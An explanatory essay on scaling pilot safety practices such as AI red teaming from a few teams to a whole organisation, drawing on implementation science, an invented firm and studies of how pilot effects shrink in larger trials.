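# Scaling pilot safety practices from a few teams to a whole organisation

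## What pilots, demonstration sites and scale-up are

When companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products introduce a new safety practice, a few teams often try it first, and managers look at the results before the company decides whether every team should adopt it. Hospitals, schools and governments face the same step when they move a new treatment, lesson plan or service from a few sites into general use. Researchers have studied this step for decades, and it often goes badly. In *Spreading and scaling up innovation and improvement*, a 2019 review of health care research, Greenhalgh and Papoutsi observe that innovations rarely reach widespread use even when the evidence for them is strong.

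### Evaluation and red teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Testers run a set of requests through the system, and people or software mark each answer against fixed criteria, such as whether the system refused. This produces a score, and the testers can repeat the test on the next version. In 2026, for example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with computer attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies run many such tests on a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers child safety, self-harm, political bias and election integrity, among other subjects, and compares many of the results with those of the previous model.

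Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the flaws. Red teamers explore the system and follow up whatever looks odd. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries probed GPT-4o in four phases. The model can hold a spoken conversation, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how red teaming of its speech turned up cases in which it unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Few people writing a test set in advance would have thought to check for that.

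OpenAI then turned the risks its testers had identified into structured measurements, so red teaming can show what later evaluations should test. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's red team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They point out that standard test sets make it easy to compare models but only measure harms that people already recognise. Red teaming can find new kinds of harm but takes far more human effort. Microsoft's red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams have to fix them.

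### An invented firm

In this invented example, a firm has 40 product teams, each of which releases a new version every month. Three teams volunteered to pilot red teaming. Two specialists spent two weeks on each of these teams' releases, and the number of serious flaws found before release rose from 2 to 8 per release.

### The basic terms

A pilot is a first, limited use of a practice in a few teams or sites, meant to inform a decision about wider use. *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) defines public policy pilots as limited in place and time. The decision about wider use must also still be open. A 2003 British Cabinet Office review defined a pilot as a rigorous early assessment of a policy that ministers could still adjust, and found that many government pilots did not meet this definition.

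A demonstration site, unlike a pilot, is run by people who already believe a practice works and want to show others that it does. If the invented firm invites the other 37 team leads to watch its best team at work, that team is a demonstration site, whatever the firm calls it.

Spread means repeating a practice in more teams or sites. Scale-up means building the staff, tools, budget and rules that let a whole organisation use it. A firm can manage some spread without scale-up if a fourth and fifth team borrow the specialists and everyone works a little harder, but this stops working well before 40 teams. At four working weeks to the month, three monthly releases keep three specialists busy full time, so 40 releases need 40 specialists. The firm has to hire and train them or find a way to manage with fewer. Microsoft's red team ran into this limit as the company's AI products multiplied. Bullwinkel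 and colleagues report that fully manual testing became impractical, and the team built a software tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work.

Fidelity is how closely a site carries out a practice as it was designed, and adaptation is changing the practice to fit a new site. The two can conflict, but an adaptation can also leave the essential part of the practice unchanged. For example, a team that makes a payments product might ask the specialists to concentrate on fraud. Cutting the two weeks to two days because the release is late would reduce fidelity without making the practice fit the team any better.

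Bevan, Ketley and colleagues (2024), in *Spreading and scaling innovation and improvement*, argue from long experience in the English health service that adopters tend to take on a product, such as a drug or a device, whole. They adopt a way of working as a set of principles, which each site adapts and may dilute. On that reasoning, an automated evaluation, which a team can install like any other software, should change less than red teaming as it spreads. It is also hard to measure how faithfully a site has copied red teaming, because practitioners disagree about what it is. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, staff at firms that do red teaming under contract described simulated attacks to detect technical risks, while another participant compared the job to moderating content on the internet.

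Adoption is a team's use of a practice after the trial. Agreeing to use it is not enough, since all 37 remaining team leads might endorse a red-teaming policy in a meeting without any of them booking a specialist. Persistence is continued use years after support for the practice has ended. In the invented firm, teams would still be red teaming their releases long after the executive who sponsored the pilot had left and the special budget had run out. Counting teams in the first year measures adoption but not persistence.

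### What a pilot is for

Ettelt and colleagues studied three English health and social care programmes from the mid-2000s. They conducted 31 interviews with officials, researchers and site managers, and read more than 50 policy documents. They distinguish four purposes of piloting.

A pilot can be an experiment that tests whether a policy works. This requires a fair comparison, ideally with participants assigned at random, and organisers who are unsure of the answer, which researchers call equipoise. A pilot can also be early implementation of a change the organisation already intends to make, in which case it needs enough sites to make a real start. It can be a demonstration, for which organisers choose the most capable or promising sites. Finally, it can be a way to learn how to operate an unfinished policy, and for this purpose even a clumsy pilot is useful if it exposes the obstacles.

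All three programmes had more than one of these purposes, and the purposes conflicted. The Whole System Demonstrators, a £30 million programme (Ettelt and Mays, 2014, *Policy piloting as policy learning*), tried out equipment for monitoring patients at home. The government commissioned a randomised trial with over 6,000 participants. Some managers at the three sites had applied expecting to show others how to monitor patients this way, as the programme's name suggested. Two of the sites already had experience with the equipment, but the trial's rules barred them from enrolling their existing users. Meanwhile, the health department funded a network to encourage other local health organisations to invest in the technology whose benefits the trial was meant to test.

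The Individual Budgets pilots began in 2006 as a much cleaner experiment. Thirteen local authorities randomly assigned some social care users to receive a budget to buy their own services and others to keep the usual arrangements. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The sites then had to prepare for general use while explaining to the comparison group why they could not have a budget yet.

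In the Partnerships for Older People Projects, 29 partnerships set up more than 600 local schemes to keep older people out of hospital. Officials first wanted to learn from the variety of schemes. By the time they asked for a measure of the programme's overall effect, the researchers had missed the chance to select comparison groups.

Three cases are too few to show how common such shifts are, and the selection leaned towards programmes that officials were comfortable discussing. But these pilots had generous, independent research attached, so keeping a stable purpose should have been easier for them than for other pilots. In a related paper, *Policy experiments*, Ettelt and colleagues conclude that the trials had limited effect on policy decisions.

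A company can make the same mistakes faster. Suppose the invented firm's chief executive promises customers in the second month that every product will go through red teaming by the end of the year. The three teams carry on and the flaw counts keep arriving, but the firm has already committed to going ahead. The counts might still help it decide how to do so, if anyone has been recording what went wrong.

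### Why an impressive site is a poor guide

The purpose of a pilot affects which sites take part, and the sites affect the result. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses 111 randomised trials that the company Opower ran with American electricity utilities. The trials covered 8.6 million households and tested the effect of sending households a report comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101.

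The ten early trials were sound and took place in different parts of the country, but their sites were not representative of those that followed. Utilities in environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also tended to begin with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Even after Allcott adjusted for recorded differences between households, the predictions for later sites were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. An earlier academic experiment, with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

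Two large trials in the 1990s tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The trials reported deaths of 0.1% to 0.6%. Wennberg and colleagues later studied 113,300 patients who had the operation on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers older people. At hospitals that had taken part in the trials, 1.4% of these patients died around the time of the operation. At other hospitals 1.7% to 2.5% died, with the highest rate where surgeons did few of the operations. Medicare patients may have been frailer than trial patients, which would explain some of the difference from the trial results. Even so, a hospital that used the trials to estimate its own death rate would have guessed far too low.

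It can still make sense to start with the keenest or ablest sites, and Allcott notes that doing so gets the most out of a limited budget. But it is a mistake to treat their results as a forecast for everyone else. When the aim is to forecast, there are better ways to choose sites. The US Institute of Education Sciences describes a simulation study in which choosing sites at random, or to balance their characteristics, gave less biased estimates than hand-picking them, even when many of the chosen sites declined.

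The invented firm took volunteers. Its rise from 2 flaws to 8 therefore leaves a good deal unknown about the other 37 teams:

- how many serious flaws their releases contain, since the volunteers may have come forward because their products were risky
- how many of those flaws the teams already catch by other means
- why they did not volunteer, and whether they would cooperate with specialists they had not asked for
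- whether they could spare two weeks out of every monthly cycle
- whether the firm could find enough specialists as good as the ones in the pilot
- whether they would fix what the specialists found

The figures are not conclusive for the three volunteer teams either. There was no comparison group, so unusually ambitious releases could have caused part of the rise. Specialists may also call a flaw serious when the team would previously have called it minor.

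### Implementation science and the evidence it offers

Implementation science is the study of how to bring tested practices into routine use. Greenhalgh and Papoutsi trace it to the evidence-based medicine movement in Europe and North America, whose supporters wanted doctors to base their choice of treatment on research findings. Its best-known approach is to define a practice precisely, try it in one or a few settings, then repeat it elsewhere while dealing with obstacles.

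A Canadian programme for exercise and healthy eating in schools followed the whole sequence. It began with a randomised trial in 10 schools, went on to a larger trial under ordinary conditions, and then supported a further 348 schools. That last step was spread, and scale-up made it possible through 225 regional trainers, who gave more than 4,000 workshops to over 80,000 teachers. Development and piloting took six years. The programme improved some measured outcomes but not others. Greenhalgh and Papoutsi call it a rare example. They cite a review in which nearly half of successful scale-ups had not followed the sequence, and say the field now allows more local adaptation than it once did.

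There are several kinds of evidence about extending a practice from a few teams to a whole organisation. Theories of spread offer reasons why some organisations run one pilot after another without ever adopting the practices more widely. Some studies compare pilots with later, larger trials to measure how much of the effect survives, and follow-ups record which practices organisations still use years later. Hospital safety programmes provide detailed histories of success and failure. The evidence from companies includes experiments and rollout data, mostly about practices other than AI safety. It also includes interviews and firms' own accounts of red teaming and evaluation, which are closest to the subject but seldom include a comparison group.

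## Theories of how a practice spreads

Researchers disagree about what happens when a practice moves from one site to another, and therefore about how an organisation should prepare. Greenhalgh and Papoutsi sort the theories into three approaches. Implementation scientists treat spread as copying in planned stages. Complexity scientists treat it as adaptation within a system whose parts keep affecting one another. Social scientists ask why people choose, resist or rework a new practice.

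Suppose one of the invented firm's pilot teams makes a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The specialists spent their two weeks trying to make it give dangerous or abusive answers. The firm now wants to repeat the exercise with a team whose AI system approves refunds.

### Copying, adapting and choosing

Implementation scientists take a defined practice from a small trial to further sites. Staff make small changes, measure the results and keep the changes that help. Success means that the new site carries out the practice as designed. A manager who thinks this way would expect the refund team to see about the same rise in flaws found as the chatbot team, provided it gets equally skilled specialists and the same two weeks. If the rise is smaller, the manager looks for a missing part. The refund team may lack a safe copy of the payment system for the specialists to attack, in which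 case the firm should build one.

Complexity scientists start from the way people and processes depend on one another. A new practice upsets existing arrangements, so staff improvise to get their work done, and their colleagues adjust in turn. Staff also work out together what the change means, and their conclusions shape what they do next. The designers should therefore expect the practice to change, record the changes and learn from them. Success is harder to define in this approach. Greenhalgh and Papoutsi describe it as a detailed account of what changed and why, including why a site gave the practice up.

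One example is the spread of mental health services in poorer countries. Money and trained staff were scarce, and large psychiatric hospitals used much of what was available. Each problem made the others worse, so copying a single programme would not have worked. Countries combined national policy with local training and better data, and some did better than others.

On this view, red teaming could have unintended effects in the refund team. Two weeks of testing might push a release past the date when the firm's bank reviews changes. The team might then merge two monthly releases into one. The specialists would have twice as much to test in the same two weeks, although everyone had followed the rules.

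Social scientists pay more attention to routines, which include formal roles and procedures as well as custom, and are shaped by professional norms, laws and public expectations. A new practice disrupts some of these routines. People form an opinion of it, consider who is asking for it, and then use it, work around it or redesign it. The researcher aims to explain their behaviour in a way that fits the evidence. In the invented firm, fraud analysts may regard attacks on the refund system as their own job and keep what they know from the specialists. They could instead come to see sharing it as part of doing their job well, just as intensive care units in Michigan came to see joining an infection programme as something good units did.

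The three approaches overlap, and many successful programmes rely mainly on one and use parts of the others. Greenhalgh and Papoutsi suggest, as a rule of thumb, that copying alone becomes less adequate as a change gets larger, more ambitious or more contested. By that rule, a good manual would not be enough to introduce a practice that lets outsiders hold up 40 teams' releases.

### A staged model

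Barker, Reid and Schall (2016), in *A framework for scaling up health interventions*, describe a staged model in detail. They drew on earlier models and on two national programmes in Africa, which their own organisation, the American Institute for Healthcare Improvement, had helped to run. The model has four phases:

1. **Set-up.** Organisers decide what they want to spread and how far, and look for test sites and early supporters.
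2. **Developing the scalable unit.** The scalable unit is the smallest part of the organisation that resembles the whole, such as a health district with its hospital and clinics. Staff test and revise the practice there until they have a set of methods that others can use.
3. **Test of scale-up.** Organisers try these methods in more varied settings. They also test the training, supplies and data systems that full scale will need.
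4. **Full scale.** The remaining sites adopt the practice quickly, with some local adjustment but less new learning.

Barker and colleagues suggest that each phase can involve about five times as many units as the one before. South Africa's programme to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies went from parts of 3 districts to 8 districts and then to all 52. Set-up alone took two and a half years because political support was weak. Transmission fell from 19% in 2005 to under 5% in 2010. Barker and colleagues credit the programme's methods but give no figures for comparison districts, and other changes in HIV care may have contributed.

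Their second programme, in Ghana, shows more clearly why the third phase matters. It aimed to reduce deaths among mothers and young children, and began in 35 sub-districts. As it expanded to 265, the organisers found that supervisors and senior managers needed much more training than planned, and they redesigned the programme before it reached 554. They took longer to solve the problem of replacing trained mentors who left, because nobody could make a national plan for this until the health ministry became closely involved near the end.

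The invented firm's pilot looks weak compared with this model. A scalable unit would include everyone involved in a release, from the person who sets the date to the staff who handle complaints afterwards. Barker and colleagues also expect rapid expansion mainly where the unit succeeds without large extra resources, but the pilot used the equivalent of one full-time specialist per team. If the firm expanded from 3 teams to 15 first, it would learn whether it could find 15 specialists before promising red teaming to all 40 teams.

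It is hard to tell whether following Barker's framework causes success. *Scaling up of safety and quality improvement interventions in perioperative care*, a review of surgical safety programmes in low- and middle-income countries, examined 31 programmes that had reached at least three sites. The median study reported 13 of the framework's components, yet none mentioned the framework. Organisers apparently do most of these things anyway, and components that nearly every programme shares cannot explain why some do better than others.

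### Whether the stages come in order

Greenhalgh and Papoutsi present the Canadian school programme Action Schools! BC as following the full sequence, from two trials to 348 further schools, but the programme's own researchers describe a less orderly history.

The first trial ran from 2003 to 2004. McKay, Macdonald and colleagues report in *Action Schools! BC implementation* that teachers in the programme schools provided 55 to 67 minutes more physical activity a week than those in the comparison schools. The provincial government paid for expansion straight away. Nettlefold, Naylor and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling up Action Schools! BC* that 617 of the province's 1,568 elementary schools had registered by June 2005. The larger trial, with 30 schools, began that September. By the time it ended in 2007, 1,316 schools had registered, so its results came too late to inform the decision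 to expand.

Those results were also weaker. Teachers in the programme schools provided about 34 extra minutes a week in the first year. In the second year the difference was 19 minutes, small enough to be due to chance. Children's fitness improved more in the programme schools at first, but that advantage had disappeared by the end of the second year. Nettlefold and colleagues suggest several reasons. To save money, the organisers had given teachers less support than in the first trial. In the second year, teachers received a one-hour refresher instead of the original three-hour workshop, although many of them were new. The schools also lacked the enthusiastic volunteers who had championed the programme earlier.

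The figure of 348 schools seems to be a misreading. In McKay and colleagues' account, researchers invited 348 schools to take part in a survey in 2008–09. The programme eventually registered 1,474 of 1,571 schools (about 94%), but children showed little lasting benefit in its most rigorous test at scale.

The finding that nearly half of successful scale-ups did not follow the sequence comes from Indig, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Pathways for scaling up public health interventions*. They traced 40 programmes in high-income countries that had reached wide use:

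| Route to wide use | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Development, controlled test, real-world trial, wide use | 22 |
| No real-world trial | 10 |
| No controlled test | 2 |
| Neither test | 6 |

Action Schools! BC is one of the 22 programmes counted as following every stage, even though it began expanding before its tests were over. Indig and colleagues found no clear link between a programme's route and its outcome. This is weak support for skipping tests, because they only looked at programmes that had spread, and many untested programmes may have failed without being written up. The outcomes they recorded, such as becoming part of an institution's routine or going on sale, also don't show whether anyone's health improved.

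Some organisers skip the small pilot because others have already done similar work. *Systems approaches to scaling up*, a 2024 review, covers 15 programmes that their developers designed for wide use from the start. Ten of them drew on evidence from earlier programmes and went ahead without a reported need for small pilot trials.

*From trials to communities*, a 2023 study of health programmes that researchers had tested in trials, found that about a third went on to wider use. Programmes were more likely to spread if their backers used more methods to promote them, but more effective programmes were no more likely to spread. If AI red teaming spreads in the same way, its popularity will be poor evidence that it works.

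### How a practice becomes normal

A staged model gives organisers a timetable but less detail about what people at each site have to do. Normalisation process theory is a social theory about that work. May, Albers and colleagues (2022), in *Translational framework for implementation evaluation and research*, start from the idea that one group is trying to change the everyday practice of another. They describe four kinds of work that make a practice routine.

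- **Coherence** is making sense of the practice. People work out how it differs from what they do now, what it is for and what it requires of each of them.
- **Cognitive participation** is commitment. People join in, recruit colleagues and come to agree that the practice belongs in their job.
- **Collective action** is carrying it out, which includes dividing up the tasks and fitting them around other work.
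- **Reflexive monitoring** is judging how the practice is going and adjusting it.

Even a simple practice can need a lot of collective action. In one study that May and colleagues quote, a clinic introduced blood tests that staff could run on the spot. Someone had to decide which tests each patient needed, take the blood, run the tests, pass on the results and decide what to do about them. Staff divided these tasks by skill and availability, and the arrangement depended on close teamwork.

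The refund team could fail at any of the four. Its engineers might assume red teaming is the same as the automated tests they already run, which is a failure of coherence. The team lead might approve the plan while nobody volunteers to work with the specialists. The specialists might find a flaw but have no access to the system where engineers record faults. Or the exercise might run smoothly every month without anyone checking how many flaws the team had fixed. More training might fix the first problem but would do little for the third.

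May, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in a second paper with the same main title, drew 24 general strategies for applying the theory from 63 health studies. The strategies include giving each person a defined role, removing obstacles to taking part, and deciding which components a site may adapt. All 63 studies had already used normalisation process theory, and none was purely quantitative. They can therefore show that the theory describes real workplaces well, but not that organisations that follow the advice do better than others.

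Few evaluators of large programmes have used normalisation process theory. *Process Evaluations for the Scale-Up of Complex Interventions*, a 2024 review, counted 22 frameworks across the studies it covered. Only two studies used normalisation process theory, and 20 reported no theory or framework. The variety of frameworks makes it hard to compare one programme's difficulties with another's.

### Absorptive capacity

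Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside, take it in and apply it. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the idea well known in 1990, argued that it depends largely on what the organisation already knows. For example, an engineer who has attacked software before can read a red-teaming report and see which flaws are urgent, while a team without such an engineer has to trust the specialists or ignore them. The engineer also has to talk to the rest of the team, or the knowledge will stay with one person.

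Explanations based on absorptive capacity can easily become circular. If the firm infers that the refund team had low absorptive capacity only from the failure of red teaming there, it cannot use low capacity to explain that failure. It would need to measure capacity beforehand, for instance by giving every team the same five red-teaming reports and seeing how well each team reproduced the flaws and ranked them by seriousness. If the teams that did badly later struggled with red teaming too, the firm would have a reason to train such teams before sending in specialists.

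### Pilotitis

A successful pilot sometimes leads only to another pilot. Health researchers call the needless repetition of pilots of the same innovation, without wide or lasting use, "pilotitis". Scarbrough, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2024), in *Mobilizing pilot-based evidence for the spread and sustainability of innovations in healthcare*, attribute it to a conflict between convincing people at the pilot site and convincing people elsewhere. Organisers design the pilot around measures that matter at that site, often with extra support, so people elsewhere doubt that the result applies to them and ask for their own pilot.

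Scarbrough and colleagues studied the Academic Health Science Networks, 15 regional bodies that help innovations spread through the English health service. They conducted 151 interviews with staff and analysed the 53 that dealt with evidence from pilots. One interviewee recalled an old joke about how many pilots there were.

The staff saw themselves as intermediaries who carried evidence from early sites to later ones. They matched it to the audience, since doctors wanted to know about patients and procurement managers about money. They rewrote it as short summaries and instructions that a new site could use. Some tried to involve future buyers and users in the first pilot, so that it would produce the information those people would later ask for.

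In one project, staff tried to prevent urinary infections in care homes by offering residents seven structured rounds of drinks a day. They began with four homes, added five more, extended the project across the region and then published a toolkit for the rest of the country. They reported steady reductions in infections that needed antibiotics. But they had chosen the homes with the highest infection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall by themselves. The toolkit made the evidence easier to share but did not resolve this problem.

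Scarbrough and colleagues heard only from the intermediaries, and the network helped fund the research. They acknowledge that a repeat pilot that seems needless to an intermediary may seem necessary to someone else. They also did not measure whether sites with an intermediary's help adopted more innovations than sites without it.

A central safety group could do this work in the hypothetical firm. It would have to start during the pilot, which recorded only flaws, because other team leads will also want to know how many days each release was delayed and how many hours the engineers spent. Some repetition is unavoidable, since the chatbot's flaws reveal little about the refund system's and each product needs its own red teaming. The repetition becomes pilotitis when every team lead also insists on a new trial to decide whether to do red teaming at all.

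### Fidelity and adaptation

Supporters of fidelity point out that a trial tests one version of a practice. A site that changes the practice can no longer rely on the trial's result, and staff who move between sites have to learn each local version. Supporters of adaptation reply that people will not keep using something that does not fit their work. Adaptation is common in practice. In *From trials to communities*, most of the programmes that organisations put into use changed in the process.

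The Canadian schools provide evidence for both sides. The programme fixed one component, 15 extra minutes of classroom activity a day, and let schools choose most of the rest. In the larger trial, teachers delivered about 47% of that target in the first year and 35% in the second. Nettlefold and colleagues cite an estimate that a programme needs about 60% delivery to have any benefit, which would explain the disappointing results. Yet children whose teachers reached 60% improved no more than the others. But in the first trial, girls' hip bones gained significantly more strength where teachers reported at least 80% compliance. Teachers kept the records themselves and many were incomplete, so the larger trial could have missed a real effect of fidelity.

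A common compromise is to keep the core of a practice fixed and let sites change the rest. The core is not always easy to identify, and a part that one site can drop may be essential at another. The public health researcher Penelope Hawe and colleagues proposed keeping the function of each part the same and letting its form vary. In a programme to educate patients about depression, for example, every site would have to inform its patients, but each could write material to suit them.

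The function of red teaming is to find serious flaws that the product team has missed, early enough to fix them. Testers need to be independent, because a tester whose promotion depends on the release date has a reason to overlook a problem, but they can come from inside the company. Someone must also have the power to delay a release. Otherwise, the product could still reach customers with every serious flaw the testers found. That person need not be a red teamer, but should not be the manager under pressure to release on time.

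The same reasoning suggests what the firm could fix and what it could leave to each team:

| Part | Same for every team | Open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | They do not report to the manager responsible for the release | Whether they are employees or contractors, and their expertise |
| Release decision | Someone outside the team can delay a release over a serious flaw | Who that is, and how the team can appeal |
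| System | Testers attack the version that customers will get | How the team sets up a safe copy |
| Subject | Testers may pursue problems that nobody listed in advance | Where they start, such as abuse for the chatbot and fraud for refunds |
| Time | The team does not shorten testing because a release is late | The number of days, according to the size of the change |
| Records | One definition of a serious flaw, and a check on whether the team fixed it | The form of the report |

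The power to delay gives engineers a reason to steer testers away from weak features, so the firm would also have to guarantee the testers full access. The table is based only on reasoning from purpose, but the firm could test parts of it, for example by giving randomly chosen releases one week of testing instead of two and comparing the flaws found.

### Choosing between explanations

Suppose the specialists find three serious flaws in the refund system, compared with an average of eight for the pilot teams. An implementation scientist might suspect that these specialists were less skilled than the first ones. The refund system might also have fewer flaws, or its engineers might have kept the testers away from the worst parts. All three explanations fit the result. A researcher can write a persuasive account after almost any result, and in complexity science and social science a persuasive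 account counts as success.

The firm could learn more by planting ten known flaws in a test copy of each product without telling the specialists what they are. If the specialists find eight in the chatbot and four in the refund system, red teaming probably became less effective when it moved to the refund system. If they find eight in each, the refund system probably had fewer flaws in the first place. A record of which features the specialists could reach would help show whether the engineers had obstructed them. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but this matters less when the firm is comparing two products.

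The firm also could not have used any of these theories to predict whether there would be three flaws or seven. It would have needed data on how much of a pilot's effect usually remains when a practice spreads to more sites.

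## Studies that compare pilots with larger trials

Health researchers often publish a small pilot of a programme and, a few years later, a larger trial of it. Other researchers can match the two and calculate how much of the early effect remains in the larger trial. Most of these pairs concern programmes meant to change behaviour, for example by helping people stop smoking or exercise more.

Conditions in the larger trial usually still differ from those in general use. In *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (2015), Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues distinguish efficacy trials, which test a programme under the best conditions, from effectiveness trials, which test it under ordinary ones. A pilot can lead to either, and in some pairs the researchers delivered the programme themselves in both the pilot and the larger trial. The effect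 may shrink further when an organisation then introduces the programme everywhere.

### Measuring what remains

Studies of smoking and drinking count different things, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. The usual one is the standardised mean difference. It divides the difference between two groups' average results by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary:

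standardised mean difference = (programme group's mean − comparison group's mean) / standard deviation

Suppose people in a walking programme average 9,000 steps a day, a comparison group averages 8,000, and the standard deviation is 2,500. The standardised mean difference is 1,000 / 2,500, or 0.4. If a larger trial of the programme finds 0.2, half the effect remains. The general formula is:

retained effect = larger-trial effect / pilot effect × 100

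A result above 100% means the programme did better in the larger trial, and a negative result means the effect went in the opposite direction. The formula also works with plain numbers, such as steps per day, if both studies measured the same thing.

Studies use the term "scale-up penalty" in two opposite ways. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the share of the pilot's effect that remains in the larger trial, so a penalty of 33% means that two-thirds of the effect was lost. *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up* (Lane, McCrabb and colleagues, 2021) subtracts that share from 100, so a penalty of 33% would mean that one-third was lost. The 2021 paper also cites a median of 55% from a review of crime prevention programmes, but describes it in one place as the share lost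 and in another as the share kept.

The standardised mean difference can exaggerate how much of an effect is lost at scale. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, point out that small programmes often serve pupils who resemble one another, so their test scores vary less. If tutoring raises scores by 5 points in a group with a standard deviation of 10, the effect is 0.5. The same 5-point gain in a more varied group with a standard deviation of 15 gives an effect of 0.33, so the retained effect would be 67%.

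### Pairs of health trials

Von Klinggraeff and colleagues looked for pairs of trials on four subjects: smoking, alcohol, violence between people, and behaviour that spreads sexually transmitted infections. They found 69 pairs and could use the results of 47 in the main analysis.

They also checked each pair for generalizability biases, which are features of a pilot that improve its result and are likely to be missing at larger scale. The most common was extra support for the people carrying out the programme, which appeared in 26 of the 69 pairs. The next most common was delivery by people with more expertise, which appeared in 14. Others included a shorter programme, more frequent sessions and a more convenient setting.

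| Generalizability bias | Average change in standardised mean difference | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | −0.24 | 33% to 49% |
| In the pilot but not the larger trial | −0.38 | −24% to 70% |
| In both | −0.19 | 26% to 104% |

On average, the programmes lost at least half of their effect even where the researchers found no bias. The average drop was larger where the pilot had a bias that the larger trial removed.

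The researchers ran a separate calculation for each bias, and the percentage ranges appear to run from the lowest to the highest of the resulting averages, not from the worst to the best result of an individual programme. Individual programmes would vary more. A pair in the first row was not necessarily free of every bias, because a pair without expert delivery could still have had extra support. Only 11 of the 69 pairs were free of every bias.

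Von Klinggraeff and colleagues urge caution about the difference between the rows. It was in the direction they expected, but with so few pairs the estimates were too imprecise to show that biased pilots did clearly worse. The researchers could not analyse the four subjects separately, and they may have missed some biases because articles often omit who delivered a programme. They also found that a bias in the pilot did not change the odds of a statistically significant result in the larger trial.

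Programmes to increase physical activity vary even more. Lane and colleagues found ten that had expanded after a successful randomised trial, and could compare results before and after expansion for six of them. Across nine measures, the expanded programmes kept between 25% and 132% of their original effect, with a median of 59%. Both the median and the highest figure came from a programme that encouraged fathers to exercise with their children. Fathers gained 2,139 steps a day over the comparison group in the first trial and 1,258 in the larger one, while their children's gain rose from 1,228 steps to 1,625.

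Some of these comparisons are rough. For one programme for older adults, the earlier figure showed the change after 12 months in a randomised trial, while the later one showed the change after 6 months with no comparison group. The Canadian programme Action Schools! BC was among the ten, but the review left it out of the calculation because its larger trial reported how many minutes of activity teachers provided, not how active the children were.

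### Nudges, tutoring and online therapy

Another way to study the loss is to compare many small trials with many large ones, even if they tested different programmes. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) did this for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice or a request. For example, a city might send a simpler letter about an unpaid bill or remind people to get vaccinated.

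Researchers compared 26 nudge trials from academic journals with 126 run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. One unit worked mainly with cities and the other with federal agencies. Both kept records of every trial, including the unsuccessful ones, and gave the researchers access to all of them. The data cover how well the nudges worked, but not whether the cities kept using them.

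In trials published in journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, about 16% as much. The units were not repeating the published trials, so this percentage is not strictly a retained effect. Fewer people in the units' trials took the desired action without a nudge. On a scale that allows for this (log odds), the units' average effect was about 54% of the journals'.

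DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap in percentage points to selective publication. Researchers may not write up a trial that finds nothing, and journals may reject it if they do. In the published sample, nine papers had a best result that was just statistically significant, and two had one that fell just short. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. After they corrected for this, the average effect in the journals fell from 8.7 points to 3.9. The correction removes 4.8 points of a 7.3-point gap, or 66%, and a second version of their model gave 77%.

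Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. The academic trials, for instance, more often involved meeting people in person, while the units mostly sent emails, letters and postcards. The estimates are uncertain. In a 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos had concluded that selective publication could account for the whole gap.

Selective publication does more damage when trials are small. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group that received a nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the typical nudge-unit trial. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 6 points or more, so a small trial of a weak nudge reaches significance mainly when luck has inflated the result. The researchers simulated shrinking the units' trials to the size of the academic ones and putting them through the same selection. The average effect rose from 1.4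 points to 3.35, although the simulated nudges worked no better. With small trials but no selection, it stayed at 1.4.

Familiarity with the published evidence did not help academics predict results at scale. Before the results came out, the researchers asked 66 academics and 28 nudge-unit staff to guess the average effect in the units' trials. The median guess was 4 points among the academics and 1.95 among the staff, who were much closer to the actual result.

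Tutoring also tends to have smaller effects in larger programmes. Kraft and colleagues combined 265 randomised trials and found that tutoring raised test scores by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. In the trials most relevant to American school policy, the gain was 0.21 for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. Unlike the nudge study, theirs found only mixed evidence that selective reporting explained the difference. Larger programmes also differed in how many pupils shared a tutor and how much tutoring each pupil received. Programmes that followed a set of recommended practices lost less of their effect at larger scale.

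Some services do not weaken as they grow. *Evidence-Based Mental Health at Scale* describes a digital programme that employers offer to staff with depression or anxiety. Its coverage grew from about 260,000 people to 9.6 million in three and a half years, and patients' improvement relative to a benchmark from earlier research increased slightly. The study had no randomised comparison group, and the service may have improved for reasons unrelated to its size. Still, a company that delivers a practice through software can correct a fault once for every user, which a programme that depends on thousands of teachers cannot do.

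### Why effects shrink

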